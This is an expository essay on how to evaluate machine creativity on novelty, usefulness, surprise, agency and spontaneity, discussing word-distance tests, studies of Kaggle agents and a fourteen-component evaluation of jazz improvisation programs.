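# Evaluating machine creativity on novelty, usefulness, surprise, agency and spontaneity

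## The five dimensions and where they come from

Creativity is the ability to produce ideas or works that are new and, on most accounts, worth having. Psychologists have treated it as a field of research since about 1950. Researchers in computational creativity, a branch of artificial intelligence, build programs that write, paint, compose or solve problems, and they face the same difficulty as psychologists in judging how creative a result is. Most tests of machines score novelty and usefulness. In *Creativity in AI*, a survey of what AI systems could do in language, art, science and problem-solving, Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024) argued that surprise, agency and spontaneity matter just as much.

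An answer from the Alternative Uses Task can illustrate the five dimensions. In this psychological test, which goes back to J. P. Guilford, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Suppose someone suggests heating the brick in the oven, wrapping it in a towel and putting it at the foot of a cold bed.

Novelty is how far an output differs from what existed before, either for its maker or for everyone. Warming a bed with a hot brick may be new to the person who thought of it, but people did it for generations. Usefulness is how well an output serves its purpose, and the brick does well here because it cools slowly. Surprise is how far an output violates what a given observer expected. The brick idea might surprise a student judging it, but not someone who grew up in an unheated farmhouse.

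The other two questions are about the person and how they reached the answer. Agency is the capacity to act intentionally, by setting or adopting goals and choosing how to pursue them. Our test-taker adopted the tester's goal, and perhaps passed over "doorstop" because it seemed dull. Spontaneity is the partial independence of the creative process from the maker's existing knowledge and methods, so that the maker neither foresees nor fully controls the result. The test-taker would show little spontaneity by listing a brick's properties (heavy, hard, slow to cool) and deriving a use from each, and more if the cold bed suddenly came to mind while they were thinking about garden walls, though the written answer would look the same.

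### Novelty and usefulness

The standard definition of creativity in psychology requires both novelty and usefulness. Stein proposed a version in 1953 and Barron another in 1955, and later writers usually cite Runco and Jaeger's 2012 summary. Many authors write "originality" for novelty, and "value", "effectiveness" or "appropriateness" for usefulness.

The usefulness criterion excludes things that are new but worthless. A random string of letters is almost certainly new, but nobody would call it creative. Kant wrote in 1790 that "there can be original nonsense". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) sets out a common reading on which Kant therefore required works of genius to be exemplary as well as original.

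Requiring creative products to be valuable is problematic because people can be creative in designing instruments of torture, which are hardly valuable in any ordinary sense. The philosopher Paisley Livingston answers that a creative product only has to be effective for its intended end, whatever the morality of that end. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject even this condition. They imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly, and hold that it could still be creative although it fails at its purpose. Livingston's version seems good enough for testing, because a tester who has set a task can check whether an answer accomplishes it without judging whether the task was worth doing.

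A harder problem for testers is that novelty and usefulness are both relative. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, points out that novelty is always relative to some group or history, and usefulness to some norm. Betty, a New Caledonian crow, got food with a tool she had never built before or seen another crow build. Van Gogh's paintings count as creative against the history of art and by the standards of present-day critics. Both satisfy the standard definition, but relative to quite different histories and norms. The definition also doesn't specify who judges, as Runco and Jaeger themselves acknowledged. Two tests of the same machine's "novelty and usefulness" can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

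The philosopher Margaret Boden uses the term psychological creativity, or P-creativity, for ideas that are new to the person who has them, and historical creativity, or H-creativity, for ideas that nobody has had before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first, so it counts as P-creative. Any idea that is new in history must also be new to its maker, so H-creativity is a special case of P-creativity.

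Personal novelty depends on where the idea came from. Kronfeldner (2017) argues in *Explaining creativity* that the test is causal, so an earlier original counts against a maker only if the maker copied it, directly or through someone else. We can ask what the girl in the *Macbeth* example has read, but for a language model we would have to search its training data. Ismayilzada and colleagues note that developers often keep these data private and that models sometimes reproduce long passages from them. In practice, it can be easier to show that a machine's result is new to the world than to show that a familiar-looking one is new to the machine.

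### Surprise

Boden defines creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes three sorts of surprise and matches each to a type of creativity.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as the girl did with sleep and knitting. It surprises us as an improbable event does, like an outsider winning the Derby. Exploratory creativity works within a structured style of thought, such as chess, the sonnet or a branch of chemistry, which Boden calls a conceptual space. It surprises us because we thought we knew the style but hadn't realized it allowed such an idea. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space so that people can think something previously unthinkable, and the reaction is closer to disbelief. One of Boden's examples is Schoenberg's atonal music, which drops the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key.

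The border between the last two types is not firm. Alan Bundy, a computer scientist, gave an example from rugby in his comment on *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), a shorter version of Boden's essay. A team that finds a new tactic within the rules is exploring, and the board that rewrites the rules is transforming the game. But the board is also exploring a space of possible rule changes, which must keep the game safe and watchable. If so, whether a program has "transformed" anything depends partly on which space the observer has in mind and on whether a programmer laid out the larger space beforehand.

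Psychologists reached a similar third criterion by way of patent law. The United States Patent Office grants protection to inventions that are new, useful and nonobvious. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, renamed the last of these surprise and proposed scoring each from 0 to 1 and multiplying:

C = N × U × S

where C is creativity, N novelty, U utility and S surprise. The multiplication matters. Someone who reinvents the wheel today has a very useful object with no novelty, and an aeroplane made of cinder blocks has plenty of novelty and no use. Adding up the scores would make both look fairly creative, while multiplying gives each a zero. An idea with full marks for utility and 0.5 for each of the other two comes out at 0.25.

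Surprise (S) seems to measure something that novelty (N) does not. Simonton gives the example of a conspiracy theory from a man who believes that he is Jesus Christ. The theory may be entirely new, but it is not very surprising to anyone who knows the delusion behind it. It would score zero even if it were surprising, though, because it has no use.

A second, more important example involves the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction and Einstein's special relativity both explain this result with equivalent equations. Simonton therefore treats them as equally novel and equally useful, and credits Einstein with more creativity because relativity relied less on the standard tools of physics and so was more surprising. One can object that equivalent equations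 do not make two theories equally novel when one keeps the ether and the other does without it. If relativity was simply more novel, novelty already accounts for the difference in creativity.

The meaning of S also shifts somewhat. The Patent Office asks whether an invention would have been obvious to an observer with "ordinary skill in the art". Simonton adopts this test but adds that surprise falls towards zero to the degree that expertise in the field generated the idea, which depends on the maker rather than the observer. The two criteria can give different results. For example, a program might use entirely routine calculation to reach a move that no expert would have expected. It is probably clearer to define surprise by the observer's expectations and to cover the maker's routines under spontaneity.

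### Agency and spontaneity

The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that creativity requires an agent. In his example, a person walking through a studio accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. The picture is new, has value, and may well surprise everyone. Yet it seems odd to call the spill creative, because nobody meant to make anything.

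*Creativity Reconsidered* describes this requirement of intentional agency as a frequent addition to the standard definition, and one that generative AI has challenged.

*Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) observes that adding this condition makes creativity a markedly human-centred notion. The condition is also less widely supported than its intuitive appeal suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more philosophers explicitly endorse it than any other condition on the creative process, but they are still only a handful, and many psychologists do not mention it.

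Fewer accounts of creativity include spontaneity. Kronfeldner contrasts it with method and routine, using the example of a potter who has invented a technique for making pots. Inventing the technique may have been creative, but making the next pot with it is not, even though the pot is new and the technique is the potter's own, because the potter is following a procedure whose result is known in advance. Spontaneity need only be partial, since nobody creates without drawing on what they have learned.

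Kronfeldner argues that the intention required for agency is compatible with the loss of control required for spontaneity. A maker can have a goal, and even try out solutions on purpose, without controlling how or when a good one turns up.

### The 2024 proposal

Ismayilzada and colleagues argue for scoring all five dimensions in one short passage near the end of their survey. They observe that most work evaluates novelty and usefulness, and call surprise, agency and spontaneity "equally important". They reason that people usually want to communicate an emotion or a deeper meaning, and that the human creative process combines spontaneous "Aha" moments with deliberate decisions at each step. An Aha moment is the sudden experience of seeing a solution, which psychologists call insight.

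This picture is plausible, but the passage offers little evidence for it, and the supporting footnote cites an essay in *The New Yorker*. Elsewhere the survey describes Graham Wallas's 1926 model of the creative process, which fits the picture fairly well: preparation, incubation while the problem is set aside, inspiration, and verification. But Wallas's model is also a theory, and the claim about people needs experimental evidence. Even if the claim is true of people, it doesn't follow that a machine has to work the same way to be creative. However, an evaluation that ignores the process cannot show whether machines create as people do.

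The survey also gives little guidance on how to carry out its own recommendation. It defines agency as a capacity for beliefs, desires or intentional states, adds that the creative act must be intentional, and explains spontaneity in a few sentences about not knowing the end at the outset. It lists measures for surprise, some from information theory and others based on how far the meaning shifts between consecutive parts of a story, but none for agency or spontaneity. Although it calls for five dimensions, the rest of the survey uses Boden's three-part definition of creativity.

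Ismayilzada and colleagues write that current AI systems lack agency, and that developers typically train them to generate the most likely output, which leaves no room for intentional or spontaneous action. They were judging the systems of October 2024, and experiments on insight and planning in newer models can now test that judgement. Even then, inferring behaviour from training was hasty, because developers can make a model's choice of words more random by raising a setting called temperature, so a model need not produce the likeliest text. But they also report that temperature has only a weak relation to novelty, and randomness alone would not amount to spontaneity in a process meant to solve a problem.

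Since 2024, tests of machine creativity have begun to include surprise. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) presents a benchmark that scores usefulness, originality and surprise across tasks ranging from code to storytelling. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ratings from humans and a model judge (a language model that scores outputs) on eleven dimensions, including novelty, surprise, usefulness, elaboration and authenticity. Neither list includes agency or spontaneity.

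### What a tester has to look at

The omission is fairly easy to explain. A rater can judge the novelty of a finished story but has no obvious way to see how it was made. Creativity researchers have terms for this distinction between product and process. In 1961, Rhodes drew on forty definitions of creativity and sixteen of imagination, and sorted what they covered into four perspectives: person, process, product and press. Rhodes used "press" to mean the environment that influences the maker, and later usage also includes the environment that receives the work.

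Jordanous applies the scheme to machines in *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity*. The person becomes the program or agent, the process is whatever the program does to reach its result, and the press includes the audience. The mapping is not always clear-cut, since the person could also be the programmer or a user who works with the system.

Researchers have long argued over whether to judge creativity from the finished output alone (product evaluation) or to also consider how the maker produced it (process evaluation). Graeme Ritchie defended product evaluation by arguing that we normally judge human work this way, because we cannot easily observe the process behind it. Simon Colton replied with an example of two nearly identical paintings of dots. In one, the artist placed the dots at random, and in the other, their positions represent the artist's friendships. Colton expects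 buyers to prefer the second. Jordanous reasonably questions whether the example concerns creativity or just appeal. But experiments show that people make assumptions about process when they judge a product, so these assumptions affect their scores even when they are told nothing about the process.

A 2024 study by Nath and colleagues, described in Ismayilzada's survey, evaluated process by comparing how people and language models move through the Alternative Uses Task. A participant can persist with one kind of use for an object such as a brick or switch flexibly between kinds. People showed a mixture of the two pathways, while models leaned towards one or the other. Scoring each answer for originality would not reveal this difference, because it lies in the sequence of answers. The difference still falls short of showing that anyone had an insight or made a decision.

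*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) holds that effectiveness, originality, novelty, surprise and value all concern external aspects of a creation, so they can be judged from the output alone. This is nearly right, but judging surprise also requires an observer with expectations, and judging personal novelty requires some record of what the maker had already encountered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead classes surprise as a condition on the process, because Boden is mainly interested in how a mind manages to produce something surprising. The observer's surprise is easier to measure, because a tester can record it without knowing anything about the writer.

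Agency and spontaneity can't be judged from the output alone. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) argues that evaluating outputs is insufficient, and separates questions about what the machine does while generating from questions about its autonomy, intention and understanding. Spontaneity belongs mostly to the first group and agency to the second. Psychologists can study either in a person by watching the work in progress or asking for a report at the moment a solution arrives. With a language model, they can read the reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes while working towards an answer, or examine the computations inside the network. Each method gives evidence about the process but can mislead, since people misremember how they reached an idea and a model's trace may not match the computation that produced its answer.

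## The unrelated-words test: what scoring novelty and usefulness captures

In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), a person or a language model writes ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, in all their meanings and uses. Jay Olson and colleagues introduced the test for people in 2021. The rules allow only single English words and exclude proper nouns and technical terms. A computer keeps the first seven valid words and calculates how far apart they are in meaning, so the test needs no human raters. Several research teams have used it to compare language models with people, with some claiming that the models are more creative and others that they are less creative.

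### Measuring the distance between words

The calculation uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns them from how people use each word in a very large body of text. The standard version of the DAT uses a set of embeddings called GloVe, which gives each word 300 numbers based on how often it occurs near other words. We can picture each list as an arrow in a space with 300 dimensions. "Spoon" and "fork" occur near similar words, so their arrows point in similar directions.

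The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives the cosine distance, which serves as the semantic distance between the words. The DAT score is the average over all pairs, multiplied by 100:

DAT = 100 × average of (1 − cos θ) over all pairs of words

Seven words make 21 pairs, so an example with three words, which make only three pairs, is easier to work out by hand. In the list "spoon, fork, glacier", the invented distances are 0.25 between "spoon" and "fork" and 0.85 for each of the other two pairs. The average is 0.65, so the list scores 65. If "lawsuit" replaces "fork", with invented distances of 0.95 from "spoon" and 0.90 from "glacier", the average rises to 0.90 and the score to 90. Scores could in theory run from 0 to 200, but they usually fall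 between about 60 and 110.

The DAT measures novelty only in a loose sense, because it compares the words in a list with each other and not with anything that existed before. Someone who copied "spoon, glacier, lawsuit" from a neighbour would also score 90.

The case for the test is that people who do well on it also tend to do well on other creativity tests. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports that DAT scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the Alternative Uses Task, the test with the brick. But scores on that task correlate at only about 0.17 to 0.22 with the creative achievements people report in their own lives. Psychologists still use the DAT, for example in *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity*, but it seems to be a modest indicator of creativity even in people.

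### Random nouns against language models

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) gave the DAT to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo and the small Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results matter mainly for what they show about the test. Each model wrote 500 lists at each of up to three temperatures. The team scored the lists with SBERT embeddings instead of GloVe, because GloVe tends to exaggerate the distances between rare words.

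The team then compared the models with two baselines that it regarded as having no creative ability. The first was 500 sets of ten nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. None of the models beat the random nouns at any temperature. The second was the same language models told to maximise their DAT score, and most of them scored higher than they had with the ordinary instructions.

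The random baseline does more damage to the case for the test. The comparison is a little unfair, since the models had instructions to avoid technical vocabulary while the random program could draw any obscure noun in WordNet. Even so, a creativity test has a problem if choosing words at random is such a good strategy. I would not draw the same conclusion from the other baseline, since a person who learns how a test is marked and then writes a better list has pursued the goal more effectively.

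Schapiro and colleagues built word lists from the embedding distances using a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step. The lists averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for language models and 78.4 for people.

Even so, the DAT may still be useful for evaluating machines. Schapiro and colleagues gave it to 55 language models and compared the scores with the models' results on seven benchmarks. DAT scores correlated at 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61 with three benchmarks of creative writing, and at 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68 after the team removed the part of the writing scores that a test of general knowledge and reasoning could predict.

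However, the DAT did not predict whether a model gives varied answers when asked the same open-ended question repeatedly. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score but included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40. Each list looks wide-ranging on its own, but a reader who had seen the earlier lists would not find the repeated word new or surprising.

### Adding a cue word

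Random nouns do well on the DAT because the test doesn't score usefulness. Nakajima and colleagues therefore designed the Conditional DAT, in which the ten nouns must differ from each other but also relate to a cue word. For the cue "unity", for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a list that included "fragmentation", "harmony", "aggregate" and "coalition".

The novelty score is the same as before. Appropriateness, which is the usefulness half of the test, depends on how close each word is to the cue:

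Appropriateness = 100 × average of (1 + cos θ) between the cue and each word

A word at right angles to the cue scores 100, and one with a cosine of 0.4 scores 140. The researchers compared each model's average appropriateness across 539 cues with that of random nouns. A model passed if its average was significantly higher at the 0.001 level, and its final score was its average novelty.

Smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, generally scored highest. Larger models kept closer to the cue and produced less varied lists. This result depends heavily on the scoring rule. Every model passed the appropriateness check at every temperature, so only novelty affected the final ranking. A model gained nothing by being more relevant than the minimum, and the easiest way to vary a list is to choose words less related to the cue. At the middle temperature, Gemini 2.0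 Flash had the smallest lead over random nouns in appropriateness, at 2.46 standard deviations, compared with 3.59 for a small group of human volunteers.

Plotting both scores puts some small and some large models on the frontier, meaning that no other model beat them on both. Whether the small ones are "more creative" depends on how much relevance we would give up for a given amount of variety. Simonton's formula, which multiplies novelty by utility and surprise, would give credit for relevance above the minimum and might well produce a different ranking.

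Nakajima and colleagues suspect that larger models write safer lists because of their size and because developers train them to follow instructions and avoid harm, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Schapiro and colleagues found partial support for this idea when they gave the ordinary DAT to five models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning cut the average number of different words a model used across 40 lists from 296 to 97, but raised the mean score from 77.4 to 81.4. So tuning seems to reduce the variety of words a model uses across lists without making the words within a single list more alike.

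### Why testers usually stop at two dimensions

The Conditional DAT defines creativity as novelty and value, the standard definition that researchers testing machines took from psychology. In *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018) describe this as the leading definition among philosophers and psychologists, and credit Boden with introducing it to computational creativity. Boden also required surprise, which many later tests left out.

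Another advantage of novelty and usefulness is that a judge can score them from the output alone. Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, proposed judging programs by their products, as we usually judge people, so that the same standard would apply to both.

Ritchie also worried about circularity, and I think this is the better argument. Researchers want to find out which mechanisms lead to creative results. If they include a favourite mechanism in the definition of creativity, programs that have it will count as more creative whatever they produce, and no experiment can test whether the mechanism helps. The same applies to spontaneity and agency. A tester who treats sudden insight as part of creativity cannot then discover that insight makes people more creative. Testers can avoid this problem by scoring the process and the product separately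 and checking whether the scores correlate.

Colton (2008) replied in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, drawing on the experience of building two programs. Judging the output had been adequate for HR, which invents mathematical concepts and conjectures, but not for The Painting Fool, an automated painter, because people who look at paintings also care about how the artist made them. In the story of the two dot paintings, the art-lover returns a week later to buy the one whose dots represent the artist's friends. With neither artist there, the art-lover can't tell which painting is which and buys neither.

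Ritchie partly answers this by treating a method as an abstract product and judging its creativity in the same way. We could then credit the artist for turning friendships into dots. But we would first have to learn that the artist had used this scheme, and nothing on the canvas shows it. The comparison with human judges is also weaker for software, because researchers can read a program's code, record what it does and run it again. Jordanous (2012), in *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems*, notes that Ritchie later made a concession for research that tests theories of creativity, where "the mechanisms are the whole point".

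For a long time the debate had little effect on practice. Around the end of 2010, Jordanous surveyed 75 papers that presented creative systems. Half of the papers had no section on evaluation, and only a third of the systems had been assessed for creativity. Researchers more often checked the quality of the output. Four papers used Ritchie's criteria, and five used Colton's "creative tripod" of skill, imagination and appreciation. People outside the development team evaluated only 25 of the 75 systems. Jordanous responded with a method based on fourteen components of creativity. Consistently scoring even two dimensions would have been an improvement on what most of the field was doing.

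The effort of scoring now matters more, because a language model can produce answers much faster than people can read them. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a benchmark that covers several kinds of task, still includes the DAT and collects 100 lists from each model, which a computer can score at almost no expense. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* that human annotation takes too many resources to use at scale, and they automated scoring on both dimensions for practical problems, research ideas and stories.

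For the novelty side, their program samples ten possible continuations at each step of an answer and groups together those that mean the same thing. It then calculates the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each group. If all ten continuations have the same meaning, H is 0, and if they fall into five equally likely groups, H is about 1.6. Model judges then decide whether the finished answer accomplishes the task.

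The entropy measure agreed moderately well with human annotators' comparisons of the breadth of models' ideas, and better than the alternatives that Tan and colleagues tried. Other researchers had originally used it to detect made-up facts, because a model tends to give scattered answers when it lacks the relevant information. Tan and colleagues reason that the scatter reflects exploration when a problem has many good answers. That is plausible, but scatter caused by uncertainty could produce the same score.

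### Machine-learning agents

Researchers have also evaluated AI agents, which work on a task over many steps, running code and revising their approach, on novelty and usefulness. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, August 2026) reported tests of agents on ten competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. One task was to identify diseases from photographs of cassava leaves. The agents used either GPT-5, by then a year old, or the smaller Qwen3-32B, inside software that manages the cycle of planning, coding and testing.

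The team divided each run into episodes, each beginning with a new plan and ending when the agent's code runs and earns a valid score. GPT-5, as the judge, compared each episode with the earlier ones in the same run and rated its personal novelty from 0 for a routine change to 4 for a complete rethinking of the problem. On 300 episodes, its ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of trained human annotators. Personal novelty in this sense is narrower than Boden's P-creativity, because an approach can be new within a run even if it appeared many times in the model's training data.

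To measure historical novelty, a program searched the competition's public human solutions, which numbered between 877 and 3,747, for those most similar to the agent's. GPT-5 then rated how much the agent's approach differed from them, again from 0 to 4.

Bhushan and colleagues split usefulness into feasibility and impact. An attempt is feasible if the code runs and produces a valid submission, which happened in 45.0% of attempts with GPT-5 and 26.2% with Qwen3-32B in one of the two agent frameworks, AIDE. Impact measures how far the solution gets from a basic sample submission towards the best human result:

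Impact = (agent's score − sample score) / (best human score − sample score)

If the sample scores 0.50, the best human 0.90 and the agent 0.80, for example, the impact is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75.

The average ratings for historical novelty were as follows.

| Solutions | Historical novelty (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Human bronze medallists | 0.29 |
| Human silver medallists | 0.52 |
| Human gold medallists | 0.74 |
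| Qwen3-32B in AIRA-Dojo, the other framework | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B in AIDE | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 in AIDE | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

GPT-5's solutions were almost twice as novel as those of the gold medallists, yet only 21.25% of its runs reached the level of any medal, compared with 10.85% for Qwen3-32B in AIDE. Better medals were associated with more novelty among people, but among the agents, a rise in personal novelty from one episode to the next barely predicted whether impact would also rise. In one run on the cassava task, GPT-5 reached the maximum rating for historical novelty in episode 3, then kept refining the same idea and got the same accuracy six times in a row.

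The comparison with medallists probably favours the agents somewhat. The people whose solutions are in the table submitted them after the competition had closed, when they could study what had worked for others. They had good reason to reuse the best approaches, which makes their solutions less novel but doesn't show that they were less able to invent new ones.

The bottom row of the table is a check on the method. Bhushan and colleagues took agents' solutions to one competition and rated them against human solutions to a very different one. These irrelevant answers got the highest novelty ratings, much as random nouns did on the DAT. They reasonably conclude that the agents' lower ratings on their own tasks reflect more than random difference from the human solutions. The check also confirms that a novelty score means little until we know whether the answer addresses the problem.

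The team considered measuring surprisal, which is higher when an event is less probable given what the agent currently has in memory. They rejected it because an agent could try an approach, lose it from memory and find it surprising again a few steps later. This is a good reason not to measure novelty by the agent's own surprise, but it doesn't count against asking whether an experienced Kaggle competitor would have expected the solution.

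They did examine one aspect of the process by having a model classify passages in Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces. The share of passages in which Qwen3-32B considered a fundamentally different approach fell from about 75% early in a run to about 25% by the end. This is some evidence about how the agent made decisions, but the novelty and usefulness scores did not include it.

### Luck, habit and choice

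Suppose a person taking the DAT thinks of "spoon" and "fork", notices that they are too close, and replaces "fork" with "lawsuit". A random program then draws the same final list. Both lists score 90, although only the person chose the words. Similarly, an agent that stumbles on a good approach gets the same ratings for historical novelty and impact as one that works out why it should succeed, if their code is identical. Schapiro and colleagues add that a language model could get a high DAT score from a memorised list, from something like their greedy algorithm, or from a general ability to connect remote ideas. They expect only the last to carry over to creative work.

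A random program might produce one list that fits the cue "unity", but it won't keep producing fitting lists for 539 different cues. Repeating the test can therefore rule out luck as an explanation of a system's average, though not of any particular answer. Consistency also doesn't show that a system chose its answers. GPT-5.4 clearly did not write "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists by luck, but we can't tell from the lists whether it compared the word with alternatives or produced it out of habit.

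## Four jazz programs: an evaluation on fourteen components

Judges are more likely to distinguish a program's choices from habit or luck if they know how the program works. Jordanous tried this approach in the 2012 paper that also surveyed 75 creative systems. Six experts each studied two of four programs that improvise music and scored them on fourteen components of creativity. The components include counterparts to novelty, usefulness, surprise, agency and spontaneity. Ismayilzada and colleagues called for scoring all five twelve years later.

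### Where the components came from

Jordanous's method, the Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems (SPECS), has three steps. The researcher states what creativity means in general and which aspects matter most in the program's field, then turns this definition into separate standards, and tests the program against each one.

The procedure lets researchers choose the definition of creativity, as long as they state and justify it. Jordanous recommends using fourteen components drawn from academic writing about creativity. To find them, Jordanous and Keller (2016, *Modelling Creativity*) collected 30 papers on the nature of creativity, most of them chosen because they were often cited, and 60 highly cited papers on other subjects from the same disciplines and years. They then looked for words that were unusually common in the creativity papers.

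The creativity papers contained about 300,000 words and the others about 700,000, so a word with no special link to creativity should have about 30% of its uses in the creativity papers. If a word appeared 100 times in total and 60 of those uses were in the creativity papers, that would suggest a link. A statistical test left 694 words, with "thinking", "process" and "innovation" at the top.

A program then grouped words that people use in similar grammatical positions. "Concept" and "idea", for example, can both be the subject of "involve" and the object of "apply". Jordanous and Keller read through the groups and identified fourteen themes.

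This approach depends less on one theorist's preferences than most definitions do, but it measures what researchers write about, which is not quite the same as what makes something creative. The test doesn't distinguish approval from criticism, so a word can be common because authors keep arguing about it. "Program" came fifth on the list, probably because some of the papers were about computer models. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to choose the final themes.

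Novelty and surprise share a single component, Originality, which covers both new products and unexpected results. If a judge gives a program 7 for Originality, we can't tell whether the music was new or only unexpected, so the study can't show whether surprise adds anything to novelty. The Value component corresponds fairly closely to usefulness.

Several components cover parts of agency. Independence and Freedom includes autonomy over decisions, and Thinking and Evaluation includes weighing options and choosing one. Intention and Emotional Involvement includes the desire to perform a task, but it also includes emotional investment, which agency as defined here does not require.

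Spontaneity/Subconscious Processing covers both a lack of full control over the process and the ability to react quickly. These do not always occur together, since a goalkeeper may react quickly because of years of drill. Part of the Dealing with Uncertainty component is closer to Kronfeldner's idea of spontaneity because it includes avoiding routine methods. Some components, such as Domain Competence (skill and knowledge in the field) and Social Interaction and Communication, have no counterpart among the five dimensions.

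### The four programs

Al Biles's GenJam plays jazz live by stringing together short phrases from a database. In the original version, a human listener marked phrases as good or bad, and the program kept the best ones and used them to make new phrases. A later version learns from existing melodies instead.

Voyager, by George Lewis, consists of 64 software players that improvise together in an avant-garde style. Every five to seven seconds it groups some of them into a new ensemble and sets how that ensemble will sound, including which of 15 methods it will use to make melodies.

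Impro-Visor breaks existing solos into fragments, usually one bar long, and summarises their patterns as a set of rules called a grammar. To make a new solo, it picks a pattern at random for each section and chooses notes that fit.

Jordanous wrote GAmprovising, which contains a population of software improvisers. Each improviser chooses notes at random within its own limits on pitch, rhythm and number of voices. A user's preferences guide how the population evolves over generations.

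### Weights and ratings

To find out which components matter in improvisation, Jordanous sent a questionnaire to 34 people, nearly all of them musicians. They described what ten groups of words meant to them in improvisation, and then what "creativity" meant. Jordanous matched each point they made about creativity to a component, and subtracted negative mentions from positive ones. Domain Competence had 43 positive mentions and 6 negative, because some respondents thought that players can rely too much on expertise. Each component's weight was its share of the total, which was 295, so Intention and Emotional Involvement, with 41 mentions, had a weight of 13.9%.

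The six judges were improvisers who had also studied or worked in programming, and none had answered the questionnaire. Three judges rated each program. They had 30 minutes to learn about it from recordings, a paper describing it, and any reviews or interviews with its programmer. Jordanous then interviewed them and asked for a rating from 0 to 10 on each component.

The weighted rating for a component is:

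Weighted rating = rating × weight / 10

GenJam averaged about 8.3 for Social Interaction and Communication, which has a weight of 14.9%, so its weighted rating was 8.3 × 14.9 / 10, or 12.4. It averaged about 5.5 for Spontaneity, which has a weight of 5.4%, so its weighted rating there was only 3.0. Jordanous's doctoral thesis lists these averages for every program except Impro-Visor.

| Component | Weight (%) | GenJam | Voyager | GAmprovising |
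|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Interaction and Communication | 14.9 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| Intention and Emotional Involvement | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Domain Competence | 12.5 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Active Involvement and Persistence | 7.8 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Variety, Divergence and Experimentation | 7.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Dealing with Uncertainty | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Originality | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
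| Independence and Freedom | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Progression and Development | 5.4 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Spontaneity/Subconscious Processing | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Thinking and Evaluation | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Value | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Generation of Results | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| General Intellect | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

GenJam's overall score was 5.0, the sum of its fourteen weighted ratings (70.7) divided by 14. Voyager scored 3.3, Impro-Visor 2.5 and GAmprovising 2.4. The highest possible score is about 7.1, not 10, because the weights add up to 100 and the total is divided by 14. GenJam therefore earned about 71% of the available marks, compared with 46% for Voyager, 35% for Impro-Visor and 34% for GAmprovising.

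Originality and Value together carry only 10.9% of the weight. A program with zero for both could still score 6.4 out of 7.1, although the standard definition would not count it as creative. In *What makes musical improvisation creative?* (2012), Jordanous and Keller conclude that the process of improvisation matters more than its products. That is plausible for jazz, where much of the interest lies in how players respond to each other. Mathematicians would presumably give Value a higher weight, because a proof that fails has little value however it was produced.

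The extra components made surprisingly little difference to the ranking. If we convert the figures in the table back to the original scale and average only Originality and Value, GenJam gets about 6.9, Voyager 4.8 and GAmprovising 4.2. This is the same order as in the full evaluation.

One reason is that GenJam had the highest average on 12 of the 14 components before weighting. It may have been the best program in most respects, or there may have been a halo effect, in which a judge who likes a program rates it highly on everything. Jordanous presented the components in order of importance, so the early ratings for communication and intention could have influenced the later ones. With three judges per program, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

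### How reliable the scores are

The weights are given to more decimal places than the data support. Originality had 17 mentions, Spontaneity and Independence had 16 each, and Value had 15, so a few more mentions from one respondent could have changed their order.

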